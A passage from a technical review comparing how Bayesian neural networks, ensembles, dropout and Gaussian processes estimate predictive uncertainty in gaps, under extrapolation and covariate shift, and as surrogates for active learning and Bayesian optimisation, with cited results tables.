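Computing the gradients takes one backward pass per training point. The slowest step is the matrix inversion in step 3, which takes time cubic in the number of weights. For Energy, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units has 501 weights and biases. With two such layers it has 3,051, and the inversion takes about 226 times as long. A network with a million weights would need a matrix of 10¹² entries, or four terabytes in single precision. The GP form avoids that matrix, but it takes time cubic in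 the number of observations.

One shortcut treats each layer separately and approximates the covariance of its weights as a Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a layer of 50 × 50 weights, this replaces a 2,500 × 2,500 matrix with two 50 × 50 matrices. Another shortcut treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes last-layer versions as the most practical Laplace variants.

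Ober and Rasmussen tested last-layer models on the gap splits in 2019. Their simplest version trained a network as usual, then applied Bayesian linear regression to the outputs of its last hidden layer. It failed on Energy and Naval, much as point estimates had. Ordinary training does not reward hidden units for varying inside a gap, and without that variation the model's predictive uncertainty cannot grow there. Training the hidden layers by marginal likelihood gave the worst results when the noise variance was fitted as a single number. Averaging over possible noise variances during that training avoided the catastrophic failures.

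The best of these models on the gap splits had two hidden layers and a tuned prior. In *FineMorphs*, a model with the same name as this one has the highest RMSE in the comparison on both Concrete (9.20) and Power (5.27), while a one-layer point estimate has 7.79 and 4.24. The model's good NLL must therefore come from its error bars.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues recover some of the uncertainty that the last-layer method misses. They approximate the gradients of the earlier layers by a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, fitted on the training inputs. This keeps the computation in the smaller space of the last layer. They prove that the resulting variance is never below that of the plain last-layer method. On random splits, the NLL improved from 3.39 to 3.10 on Concrete and from 0.92 to 0.75 on Energy. They did not test gap splits, where the fitted linear relation would have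 to hold in a region without training inputs.

Other recent work looks for the few directions in weight space that matter most. *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates* (2026) combines such a reduction with a check on the linearisation, comparing the linear and quadratic changes in the network's output along each direction. Where the quadratic change is large, the error bars are unreliable. The check does not require retraining the network. The software library *laplax* (2025) includes a version of the Laplace approximation that starts from a GP prior over functions, so the user can again choose a kernel and a length-scale.

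### Results on gap splits in 2026

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares three ensembles of ten networks on gap splits of eight UCI data sets. The first ensemble trains each network on randomly reweighted data. In the other two, each member has a fixed random function and a second network trained to cancel it at the training inputs. The part of the random functions that remains elsewhere represents the uncertainty. One of these two ensembles uses untrained ReLU networks as its random functions, and the other uses sums of random cosines that approximate a squared-exponential GP.

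The evaluation used AUROC to measure how well the error bars separate badly predicted points in the gap from ordinary test points. AUROC is the probability that a badly predicted gap point has a wider error bar than an ordinary test point, so 0.5 is chance. The evaluation also measured the correlation between the width of the error bars and the size of the errors, using a network trained on the full data set as a stand-in for the true function.

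| Ensemble | AUROC | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random ReLU functions | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Random cosines, length-scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Random cosines, length-scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

In a one-dimensional test, the random ReLU functions were almost straight lines over the range of the data, so cancelling them at the observations nearly cancelled them in the gaps too. The cosine functions varied over shorter distances, so they remained in the gaps. A shorter length-scale improved the detection of gaps but slightly weakened the correlation with errors. The ensemble without random functions had the highest correlation.

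Neither measure depends on the overall scale of the error bars, so making every bar ten times narrower would leave both unchanged. On Naval, both kinds of random function reached an AUROC of 1.00, so their error bars were wider in the gap than elsewhere. The bars could still have been far too narrow for the errors there, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues report no NLL that would show whether they were.

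## Predictions beyond the last observation

The gap splits leave training points on both sides of the held-out region, whereas a prediction beyond the last observation has them on only one side and can be arbitrarily far from them. In the earlier example of a squared-exponential GP with two observations, the variance midway between them was 0.35 when each was one length-scale away. One length-scale beyond a single observation, it is 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63. Further out, the error bars depend increasingly on the prior, and common GP and BNN priors differ greatly there.

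### A GP and a ReLU network far from the data

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference between two inputs. The squared-exponential and Matérn kernels are stationary, and both decay to zero as the distance between inputs grows, so a GP with either kernel returns to its prior mean and variance far from all data.

A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. A hidden unit ReLU(ux + b) has a kink where ux + b = 0, so a network with one hidden layer of 50 units has at most 50 kinks. Beyond the outermost kink no unit switches on or off, and the function is a straight line, A + Bx. Deeper ReLU networks also have only finitely many pieces. Each draw of the weights gives its own A and B, so far from the data the variance is approximately

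Var(A) + 2x Cov(A, B) + x² Var(B).

The last term dominates at large x, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance. With several inputs, the same holds along any ray from the origin.

Two observations are enough to compare the two models. Let the function be −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, without noise. The ReLU model is the limiting GP of a network with one hidden layer, with the variance settings β and ω both equal to 1. For one input, its kernel is

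k(x, x′) = 1 + [|x − x′| + (π − θ)(1 + xx′)] / 2π, where θ = |arctan x − arctan x′|.

Its prior variance at both observations is 2, so the squared-exponential GP also gets variance 2, with a length-scale of 1. The table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation of each:

| x | Squared-exponential GP | Limiting GP of a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.69 ± 1.12 | 1.80 ± 0.49 |
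| 3 | 0.16 ± 1.40 | 2.55 ± 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.00 ± 1.41 | 4.03 ± 2.02 |
| 10 | 0.00 ± 1.41 | 7.70 ± 4.60 |
| 100 | 0.00 ± 1.41 | 73.7 ± 51.2 |

Either model can miss by several of its standard deviations, depending on the true function. If the true function is f(x) = x, the squared-exponential GP misses by 10 at x = 10, which is seven of its standard deviations, and farther out its error keeps growing while its standard deviation stays the same. The ReLU model misses by 2.3 at x = 10, or half a standard deviation. If the true function is instead sin(πx/2), which also passes through both observations, its value at x = 3 is −1, and the ReLU model misses by 3.6 standard deviations and the squared-exponential GP by 0.8.

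A longer length-scale delays the GP's return to zero but doesn't prevent it. A user who expects a trend can add a linear term to the kernel, which also makes the GP's error bars grow with distance. The user cannot determine from the observations alone whether to add this term.

Predictive uncertainty can grow beyond the data without correlated weights, because uncertainty about the slope is enough. Growth in a gap does require them, so a mean-field network can be overconfident between two clusters and still have error bars that widen outside them. The argument about straight pieces does not establish how quickly the error bars widen, or guarantee that they widen close to the data.

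### Side-by-side tests from 2025 and 2026

The dropout test by Djupskås and colleagues, described earlier for its gap, also covered the edges of the data. They generated curves from

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²,

with r₀, r₁ and r₂ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Beyond the data, as in the gap, the error bars of the GP and the sampled BNN widened, while those of the dropout network stayed nearly constant.

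Raising the noise standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the GP's and the dropout network's error bars at the data but hardly changed the BNN's. Even with the extra noise, the dropout network had about the same predictive variance everywhere. Its predictions also depended on the random starting weights. Across 100 sets of starting weights, its mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156, but its predictive variance was flat in every run.

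The test covered only short-range extrapolation, with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3 and training data from about −1 to 1. A dropout network's standard deviation could therefore grow slowly and still look flat across the whole plot. The two Bayesian references also behave differently from a ReLU network far from the training data. The sampled BNN used tanh units, which level off, so its error bars eventually stop growing, as the GP's do, even though the quadratic term in f keeps growing. Djupskås and colleagues judged the error bars mainly from plots, which show whether the bars widened but not whether they widened enough. They advise caution with dropout but want further experiments before rejecting it.

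Haußmann and colleagues checked the interval widths in the small test described earlier. The exact GP, the mean-field BNN, the repulsive ensemble (which penalises similarity between its members) and the network with conformal intervals all no longer achieved their stated coverage once the test set included points outside the training range. The four methods' 95% bands were similar inside that range but visibly different outside it.

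They also computed each test point's error divided by the predicted standard deviation, which physicists call the pull. Pulls should have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The pulls matched this inside the training range, but their distribution became broader and distorted for all the methods when the test set included points outside that range. Errors outside the range were often larger than the predicted uncertainty implied.

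The GP's uncertainty bands depend on its kernel, while those of the BNN and the ensemble depend on architecture and training. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only for test points from the same distribution as the calibration data. Points beyond the training range violate that condition, and nothing in the method makes the intervals widen there.

The coverage figures combine points inside and outside the training range, so they understate how badly the intervals fail outside it. If a third of the test points lay outside the range, and the intervals contained 95% of the values inside but only 50% of those outside, overall coverage would still be 80%. The test also used a single function, so its results are not enough to rank the four methods for extrapolation in general.

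Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study of binary classification, *Calibrated and uncertain?*, which tested six methods on three synthetic data sets. All six were reasonably calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the deep-learning methods, which included dropout and ensembles, gave consistently more uncertain predictions away from the training data.

### Faster growth for ReLU networks

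In the table of two observations, the ReLU model's mean and standard deviation both eventually grow in proportion to x, at rates of about 0.73 and 0.52. Zero therefore stays about 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction, however large x becomes. This fixed ratio affects classification, where a logistic function σ converts the network's output score into a probability.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this case. For a score with mean m and variance v, the probability is approximately

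σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

A point estimate has v = 0, so as the score grows along a ray, the confidence approaches 100%. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution with some variance in every direction, √v grows as fast as m and the confidence levels off, at about 91% with the rates above. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep this limit below 100%.

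Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks on images of random noise with pixel values multiplied by 100. A network trained to separate two handwritten digits was 100% confident on these images as a point estimate and 67.5% confident with a last-layer Laplace approximation. For two classes of small photographs, the figures were 98.9% and 50.6%. The ideal in both tests would be 50%. The limit that confidence approaches far from the training data can still be very high. For a network trained on all ten digits, with noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method remained 99.9% confident, while a Laplace approximation over all layers averaged 55.6%. These tests favoured the Laplace method because they had tuned its prior variance to lower the confidence on random noise.

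The levelling-off may explain a result in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues, 2021). On two well-separated clusters, a GP classifier with a squared-exponential kernel was uncertain everywhere far from the data, whereas a BNN sampled with HMC and a dropout network were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes.

To bring the confidence all the way down, the standard deviation has to grow faster than the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding a GP to a network that has already been through training. The GP represents infinitely many ReLU units with kinks spread evenly from zero outwards, so new units keep switching on however far x goes. A unit with its kink at c contributes a variance proportional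 to (x − c)² once x has passed c. Adding these contributions for all c between 0 and x gives

k(x, x) = τ²x³ / 3,

where τ² sets the overall size. A mirror-image set of units covers negative x, and for several inputs the method averages the kernel over them.

With the extra GP, the variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The GP's own variance is close to zero near the origin, so it hardly affects the fit if the user first shifts and scales the inputs to lie there. The user can add this variance to the network's own without retraining or changing the predicted mean.

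In the earlier example, τ² = 0.01 adds a standard deviation of only 0.06 at x = 1. It raises the total standard deviation from 4.6 to 4.9 at x = 10, and from 51 to 77 at x = 100. The correction is therefore small until x is far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues addressed this by applying the same kernel to the outputs of the hidden layers, where unfamiliar inputs can be far from the training data even if they are close in the original units.

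With that addition, the false-positive rate for detecting unfamiliar images, measured at a 95% true-positive rate, fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for a network trained on handwritten digits, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for one trained on small photographs. Tuning on artificial noise images as well lowered the second network's rate to 24.2% but slightly worsened its calibration on ordinary images.

These experiments were all on image classification, where uniform probabilities are a natural target far from the data, but regression has no such target. The method does not change the mean, which still follows a straight line, so it cannot reduce the RMSE. Cubic growth in variance is as much an assumption as quadratic growth.

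### Activations that imitate stationary kernels

Another approach is to change the network's prior so that its predictions return to zero as a stationary GP's do. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, started from a Matérn kernel and derived the activation function that produces it in an infinitely wide layer. Up to a constant, a unit with input z outputs

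z^(ν − ½) exp(−√(2ν) z/ℓ)

for positive z and zero otherwise, where ν controls the smoothness of the kernel. For ν above ½ the output rises and then dies away, so unlike a ReLU, each unit responds mainly to a limited stretch of the input.

The model's kernel matches the Matérn kernel only near the origin. The biases have a Gaussian prior, so few units respond to inputs far from the origin, and the kernel is the Matérn kernel multiplied by exp(−x²/2w²) and exp(−x′²/2w²), where w² is ℓ² plus twice the prior variance of the biases. If ℓ and that variance are both 1, the prior variance of the function at x = 3 is 5% of its value at the origin, and at x = 5 it is 0.02%. Far from the data, the model therefore predicts zero with almost no uncertainty. This is worse than a squared-exponential GP, which also predicts zero there but with wide error bars.

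In one-dimensional regression plots, dropout networks with 50 of these units behaved much like the corresponding GPs. But Meronen and colleagues note that the overall width of the networks' error bars depended strongly on settings such as the dropout rate.

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, removed the unwanted factor by using activations that repeat forever. The simplest is √2 sin(ux + b), with the bias b uniform between −π and π. For two inputs, the product of the outputs is

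2 sin(ux + b) sin(ux′ + b) = cos(u(x − x′)) − cos(u(x + x′) + 2b).

Averaging over b removes the last term, so the kernel is the average of cos(u(x − x′)) over the prior on u and depends only on x − x′. A Gaussian prior on u gives the squared-exponential kernel, and a Student-t prior with 2ν degrees of freedom gives a Matérn kernel. The prior variance is the same everywhere, so the error bars return to a constant width far from the data.

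Meronen and colleagues also tried the activations in deep networks on standard regression data, using a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation for inference. The table gives the NLL from ten-fold cross-validation:

| Activation of the last hidden layer | Boston | Airfoil | Elevators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Locally stationary, Matérn-3/2 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Sine, Matérn-3/2 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

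On Boston, the differences are no larger than the spread across the ten folds. On Airfoil, most of the improvement over ReLU comes from smaller prediction errors, since the RMSE fell from 0.41 to 0.27. Random folds also require little extrapolation, so the evidence for better error bars far from the training data comes from small illustrations and image tests.

A network has finitely many units, so its function is a finite sum of waves. Its predictions can be overconfident if the data determine every wave, as happened with the solar record. Meronen and colleagues also found that approximate inference methods often misjudged the uncertainty in the biases, so the networks needed many hidden units. With HMC, 30 units were enough on a small classification task.

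### Inputs that never varied in training

When a model has several inputs, a test point can differ from the training data in only one of them. Suppose a model predicts a machine's output from several sensors, one of which read zero throughout the training period. If that sensor later reads 3, the model has to extrapolate in that direction, even if the other readings are similar to those in the training data. Researchers call a change in the distribution of inputs covariate shift if the relation between inputs and target stays the same.

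*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) showed that exact Bayesian inference can leave some first-layer weights at their prior distribution, however large the data set. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight w. If an input is zero in every training example, its weight has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood does not depend on w. If w is also independent of the other weights under the prior, Bayes' rule gives p(w | D) = p(w).

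A single hidden unit shows the consequences. Suppose the other inputs contribute exactly 1 to the unit, its outgoing weight is 1, and w has a standard normal prior. When the silent sensor reads 3, the predictions are:

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(1 + 3w), averaged over w | 1.76 | 2.08 |
| ReLU(1 + 3w), most probable w | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 + 3w, without the ReLU, averaged over w | 1.00 | 3.00 |

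The most probable value of w is zero, so a prediction from this point estimate doesn't depend on the sensor. Averaging over w adds variance to the prediction. In the linear model the mean stays the same, because positive and negative values of w cancel. In the ReLU unit the mean also shifts, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The added variance is reasonable because the training data contain no information about the sensor's effect, and the prior allows that effect to be large in either direction. If the sensor does matter, the point estimate is wrong and carries no indication of uncertainty, while the BNN's error bars reflect the missing information. If the sensor is irrelevant, the point estimate is right and the BNN's prediction is worse. RMSE then penalises the BNN, even though the training data justified its uncertainty.

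Izmailov and colleagues found that a BNN sampled with HMC classified 44% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly, compared with 69% for a point estimate, even though the BNN was about five percentage points more accurate on clean images. On corrupted photographs in general, a smaller BNN had a better average log-likelihood and calibration than the point estimate. When the corruption was severe, the smaller BNN's log-likelihood and calibration were much worse than those of an ensemble of ten networks.

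They do not accept that the extra uncertainty excuses the result. A person can still recognise the pixelated images, so in their view a good representation of uncertainty should not amount to "I have little idea" on such inputs. This is a fair criticism of the prior. A prior with independent weights of equal variance assumes that an unused corner pixel could matter as much as a central one, which few users believe, and Bayes' rule carries that assumption through to the prediction.

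The problem also arises when a combination of inputs stays constant. If two thermometers always agreed during training, the data determine the effect of their common reading but not of a difference between them. Very small data sets have many such combinations by chance. With 50 training digits, the HMC network was 53.4% accurate and the point estimate 66.4%, but with 1,000 the two were practically equal.

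Dropout networks and ensembles largely avoid the loss of accuracy because they stay close to point estimates, whose regularisation pushes unused weights towards zero. Izmailov and colleagues report that MFVI also performs well. This is surprising for an input that is zero throughout the training data, because only the KL term of the ELBO depends on that input's weight, so the best approximation is again the prior. For constant combinations of inputs, the earlier example with two weights suggests an explanation. In that example, MFVI reduced the variance in the unobserved direction to one eleventh of the exact value. The missing correlations that make MFVI overconfident would also reduce the effect of random weights on its mean.

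GP regression avoids only part of this problem. Its posterior mean is also its most probable function, so averaging does not make the mean worse than that function. But the mean can still change when an input that was always zero in the training data takes a new value. In a squared-exponential GP with a length-scale of 1, changing that input to 2 multiplies every covariance with the training data by exp(−2), so the predicted mean shrinks to 14% of its former value, whether or not the input matters. A longer length-scale for that input would reduce the shrinkage, but maximizing the marginal likelihood cannot identify one, because the length-scale of an input that never varied does not affect the fit.

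To address this, Izmailov and colleagues give first-layer weights a prior covariance proportional to the covariance of the training inputs, plus a small constant ε. Weights on inputs that never varied have a prior variance of only ε. This prior improved the BNN's accuracy on most corrupted images, though the BNN was still less accurate than the point estimate on some. In the sensor example, ε = 0.0001 would reduce the standard deviation of 3w from 3 to 0.03. The prediction would be accurate if the sensor is irrelevant but badly overconfident otherwise.

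## Choosing the next measurement: active learning and Bayesian optimisation

In the comparisons so far, each model received a fixed data set, and bad error bars affected only its score. In active learning, the model's uncertainty also determines which data it gets. This is useful where each measurement is expensive, such as a laboratory test or a long simulation. The usual procedure is as follows:

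1. Train the model on a few inputs whose outputs are known.
2. Compute the predictive variance at every other available input.
3. Measure the output at the input with the highest variance and add it to the training data.
4. Retrain and repeat.

With constant noise, the choice of the next measurement depends only on the ranking of the variances, so a model whose error bars are all ten times too narrow makes the same choices as one whose error bars are right. But if the error bars are too narrow in one region, the model may never select a point there, and so never get the data that would correct them.

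### Fifty choices on the Naval data

Foong and colleagues tested this procedure on the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 points and, in this version, 14 inputs. They picked it because they had already seen active learning with approximate BNNs fail there, so the experiment can help explain such failures but cannot show how common they are. Most of the variation in the inputs lies along a single direction, which means many points lie roughly between others.

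Each run started with five random labelled points and added 50 more, with complete retraining after each one. The networks had 50 units per hidden layer. HMC would have taken too long to converge at every step, so the limiting GP served as the reference. The table gives the average test RMSE over 20 runs; always predicting the mean would give an RMSE of about 1.

| Method | Choice of points | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
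|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting GP | By the model | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Limiting GP | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MFVI | By the model | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| MFVI | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | By the model | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout | Random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

When the training points were chosen at random, a network with one hidden layer trained by MFVI predicted almost as well as the GP. Active learning made the network's error six times larger but reduced the GP's by two thirds.

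Choosing points did less harm in deeper networks, but partly because MFVI's results with random points got worse. MFVI's lowest error in the table came from one hidden layer and random points. Among the approximate BNNs, choosing points clearly helped only dropout with three hidden layers, lowering its error by about 10%. Deep networks can represent useful error bars in principle, but training did not reliably produce them here.

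The Naval inputs form clusters, and the points within a cluster are at similar distances from the origin. Foong and colleagues centred the inputs at zero, so the clusters nearest the origin lie roughly between the others. One-layer MFVI chose no points from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin, and too many from the outer ones. After 50 choices, its predictions were least uncertain at inner clusters with no measured points and most uncertain at outer clusters with many. This fits the theorem that limits MFVI's variance between two points, though in 14 dimensions few points lie exactly on the line segments the theorem covers. With three hidden layers, MFVI reached more clusters but still favoured the outer ones.

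Dropout failed in a different way, because its uncertainty did not fall at clusters it had already sampled and it kept choosing points close to labelled ones. This may be because the earlier formula for dropout variance has no term for the number of observations. Dropout sometimes chose points near the origin, even though its variance is convex. Foong and colleagues suggest that the lowest variance may have been elsewhere, or that the variance formed a long valley.

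The GP chose points at the "corners" of every cluster. Its kernel and noise were fixed, so its variance did not depend on the measured outputs, and all 50 points could have been chosen before any output was measured. Its gain therefore came from covering the inputs well. A simple rule for spreading points across the clusters might have worked too, but the experiment compared the GP's choices only with random ones.

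### Searching for a maximum

Bayesian optimisation looks for the input with the highest output, such as the recipe for the strongest alloy, in as few measurements as possible. A surrogate model, usually a GP, predicts the output at untested inputs. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the next measurement goes to the input with the highest score. A common choice is expected improvement. If the best output so far is b, and the surrogate predicts mean m and standard deviation s, it equals

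EI = (m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (m − b)/s,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. For a BNN, one can instead average the improvement over sampled networks, counting any network that predicts less than b as zero.

Suppose b = 1. An input with m = 1 and s = 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.040, and one with m = 0.5 and s = 0.5 has 0.042, so the search chooses the second. If the model instead gives the second input a standard deviation of 0.25, its expected improvement drops to 0.002 and the search chooses the first. The second input is still the more uncertain of the two, so the choice depends on the width of the error bars as well as their ranking.

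### Where networks beat the standard GP

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) is the broadest comparison of surrogates. It compares a Matérn-5/2 GP with several alternatives, including BNNs sampled with HMC, ensembles of five networks, deep kernel learning, the linearised Laplace approximation and infinitely wide BNNs. It does not test MFVI or dropout. An infinitely wide BNN is also a GP, so comparing it with the Matérn GP is a comparison of two kernels.

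| Problem | Inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann (synthetic) | 6 | GP slightly ahead of HMC |
| Ackley (synthetic) | 10 | HMC ahead of the GP |
| Controller for a lunar lander | 12 | GP best |
| Pest control | 25 | Infinitely wide BNN best |
| Mobile network coverage | 30 | GP best |
| Weights of a small image classifier | over 6,000 | Infinitely wide BNN ahead of the GP |

HMC was generally the best method for finite BNNs. But on the pest-control problem, it outperformed the GP only after a search over 200 network designs, and such a search would be impractical when measurements are expensive.

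The GP's kernel assumes that the function varies at the same rate everywhere. In a one-dimensional example where the function varied much more in the middle, the GP was still stuck at a lower peak after 20 measurements, while HMC and the infinitely wide BNN had found the maximum. This is good evidence that a standard GP can be the wrong choice even with one input variable.

Ensembles did surprisingly poorly. With few measurements, separately trained networks tended to reach similar weights, so they disagreed little and the ensemble's error bars were too narrow. Standard problems of this kind rarely involve more than about 600 measurements, but the ensembles did much better on a problem with 200 inputs that started from 2,000 measurements.

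Li and colleagues also combined the mean of one surrogate with the uncertainty of another. In higher dimensions, the best combination of HMC and the GP used HMC's mean and the GP's uncertainty. Combining the infinitely wide BNN's mean with the GP's uncertainty also beat the plain GP on a range of problems. Many of the networks' successes therefore seem to come from better predictions rather than better error bars. The image classifier was an exception, where the infinitely wide BNN had both better predictions and better error bars.

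### High dimensions and the length-scale

The infinitely wide BNN succeeded most clearly on problems with many inputs. The task in one was to find the maximum of a randomly drawn neural network, which favours a network prior, but the BNN also beat the GP on random polynomials and on the image classifier problem.

The GP had a handicap there. Li and colleagues scaled each input to run from 0 to 1 and gave the length-scale a prior with mean 0.5, whatever the number of inputs. The typical distance between two random points in such a space is √(D/6), where D is the number of inputs. Under a Matérn-5/2 kernel, this gives the following correlations:

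| Inputs | Typical distance | Correlation, length-scale 0.5 | Correlation, length-scale 0.5√D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.000002 | 0.63 |

With 100 inputs and a length-scale of 0.5, an observation provides almost no information about most other points, so the GP predicts its prior mean with its prior variance nearly everywhere. Fitting the length-scale could correct this, but the marginal likelihoods suggest that it did not. On 1,000 random points from the image-classifier problem, the GP's log marginal likelihood was about −2.1 million, compared with −3,060 for the infinitely wide BNN. If the outputs had variance 1, as elsewhere in the study, treating them all as noise would give about −1,400. A GP can represent pure noise, so its settings must have been very far from the best ones.

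In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) scaled the length-scale prior with the number of input dimensions. With this change, a standard GP beat specialised methods on several high-dimensional tasks. In *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Matérn kernels did well on eleven benchmarks where the squared-exponential kernel often failed. Li and colleagues already used a Matérn kernel, so kernel family alone does not explain their result.

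The starting length-scale can be part of the problem. If it makes every correlation nearly zero, a slightly longer one hardly changes the marginal likelihood, so the optimiser has almost no gradient to follow. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, identify such vanishing gradients as a major cause of earlier failures. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) goes further and fits one length-scale for all inputs instead of one for each.

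Even a linear model can work for Bayesian optimisation with many inputs. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows why an ordinary Bayesian linear model fails. Its variance grows away from the centre and its mean rises in some direction, so expected improvement always selects a point on the boundary of the search space. Mapping the inputs onto a sphere, where every point is equally far from the centre, removes this tendency. The modified model matched the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 inputs and 1,000 measurements.

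The two linear models had nearly the same RMSE on evenly spread test points for most problems, and a squared-exponential GP was usually more accurate than both. All three had similar errors on points that a search had selected. Accuracy on evenly spread points therefore predicted poorly how well a surrogate would guide a search.

These results weaken Li and colleagues' high-dimensional findings as evidence against GPs in general, but do not overturn those findings. Doumont and colleagues did not test BNNs, so their work does not show whether a GP with suitable length-scales would beat an infinitely wide BNN.

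### Design and simulation studies since 2025

Fotias and Gaganis (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage*, compared Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes as surrogates within one framework, adapted from Li and colleagues. The task was to set injection and production rates for a simulated underground carbon store. With 16 variables, the surrogates reached similar results, and dropout ranked second. When the injection rate was added as a 17th variable, dropout fell to the bottom two. These rankings appear to come from single runs, so they may be mostly due to chance.

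The larger problem had 961 variables and four competing objectives, and Fotias and Gaganis ran it eight times. The GP had the best average result, and every other method levelled off well below it, although they had expected BNNs to do better with so many variables. They used the default GP from the BoTorch library. In recent versions, that GP's length-scale prior grows with the number of inputs, which may explain the difference from the 2023 study. HMC and variational inference took much longer to train than dropout or ensembles, without consistently better results. The variational method allowed correlations between weights, so it was not MFVI.

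Results in other applications are mixed. *High-Dimensional Surrogate Modeling for Closed-Loop Learning of Neural-Network-Parameterized Model Predictive Control* (2025) found that, for tuning the controllers of simulated systems, infinitely wide BNNs worked better than Matérn GPs when the controllers had many parameters, while the GPs remained effective when there were few. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated materials laboratories, cites a comparison in which ensembles sometimes improved faster at first, but well-tuned GPs could reach the best final values.

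Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Interpolating Neural Network (B-INN)*, propose a surrogate for large physical simulations that is close to a GP, despite its name. Its prediction is a sum of products of one-dimensional functions, with one function per input in each product. Each function is a weighted sum of fixed Gaussian bumps, and training updates the weights for one input at a time by Bayesian linear regression. Training time grows in proportion to the number of observations, not with its cube.

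In one active-learning test, the models learned the solutions of a Poisson equation in three spatial dimensions for different values of a parameter p. They began with eight values of p and chose 20 more, each time taking the value with the highest average uncertainty.

| Model | RMSE at the start | RMSE after 20 choices | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-INN | 0.000026 | 0.000002 | 261 s |
| BNN, HMC | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 8,233 s |
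| BNN, variational inference | 0.0139 | 0.0014 | 19,321 s |

B-INN had a much lower error than the variational BNN before it chose any measurements, and its error then fell by a factor of 12, against 10 for the variational BNN. The true solution is a sum of three products of one-dimensional functions, which is exactly the form B-INN assumes. The solution is also proportional to p, so knowing it at one non-zero value of p determines it at all others. In principle, the choice of measurements could therefore matter little, and the test included neither random choices nor a GP for comparison.

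Park and colleagues also configured the competing BNNs themselves. In a separate aerodynamics test, they set B-INN's length-scales individually for each input and output, but used a single training schedule for the variational BNN throughout. They acknowledge that B-INN is sensitive to such settings. Their one-dimensional test did include an exact GP, which had the lowest RMSE but could not train on more than 10,000 points on a desktop with 32 GB of memory.

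## Forecasts of predator numbers and electricity demand

The Lotka–Volterra equations are a standard model of a predator and its prey. If u is the number of prey and v the number of predators, then

du/dt = αu − βuv and dv/dt = δuv − γv.

Prey multiply at rate α, predators die at rate γ, and meetings between the two, modelled by the product uv, remove prey and feed predators. Both populations rise and fall in cycles.

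Ma and colleagues simulated such a system for 25 time units, which gave 500 training observations, and used five methods to forecast the next five time units. Three used ordinary regression on time: a dropout network, a sparse GP, and VIP, which is Ma and colleagues' method of building a GP from 20 random networks. The other two used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which runs the simulator with many parameter settings and keeps those whose output resembles the data. The last column again gives the lowest NLL possible with a constant predicted width.

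| Method | RMSE | NLL | Lowest NLL with constant width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 0.094 | 0.485 | −0.95 |
| ABC, sequential Monte Carlo | 0.357 | 0.588 | 0.39 |
| ABC, Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.307 | 0.717 | 0.24 |
| Dropout network | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Sparse GP | 0.950 | 1.266 | 1.37 |

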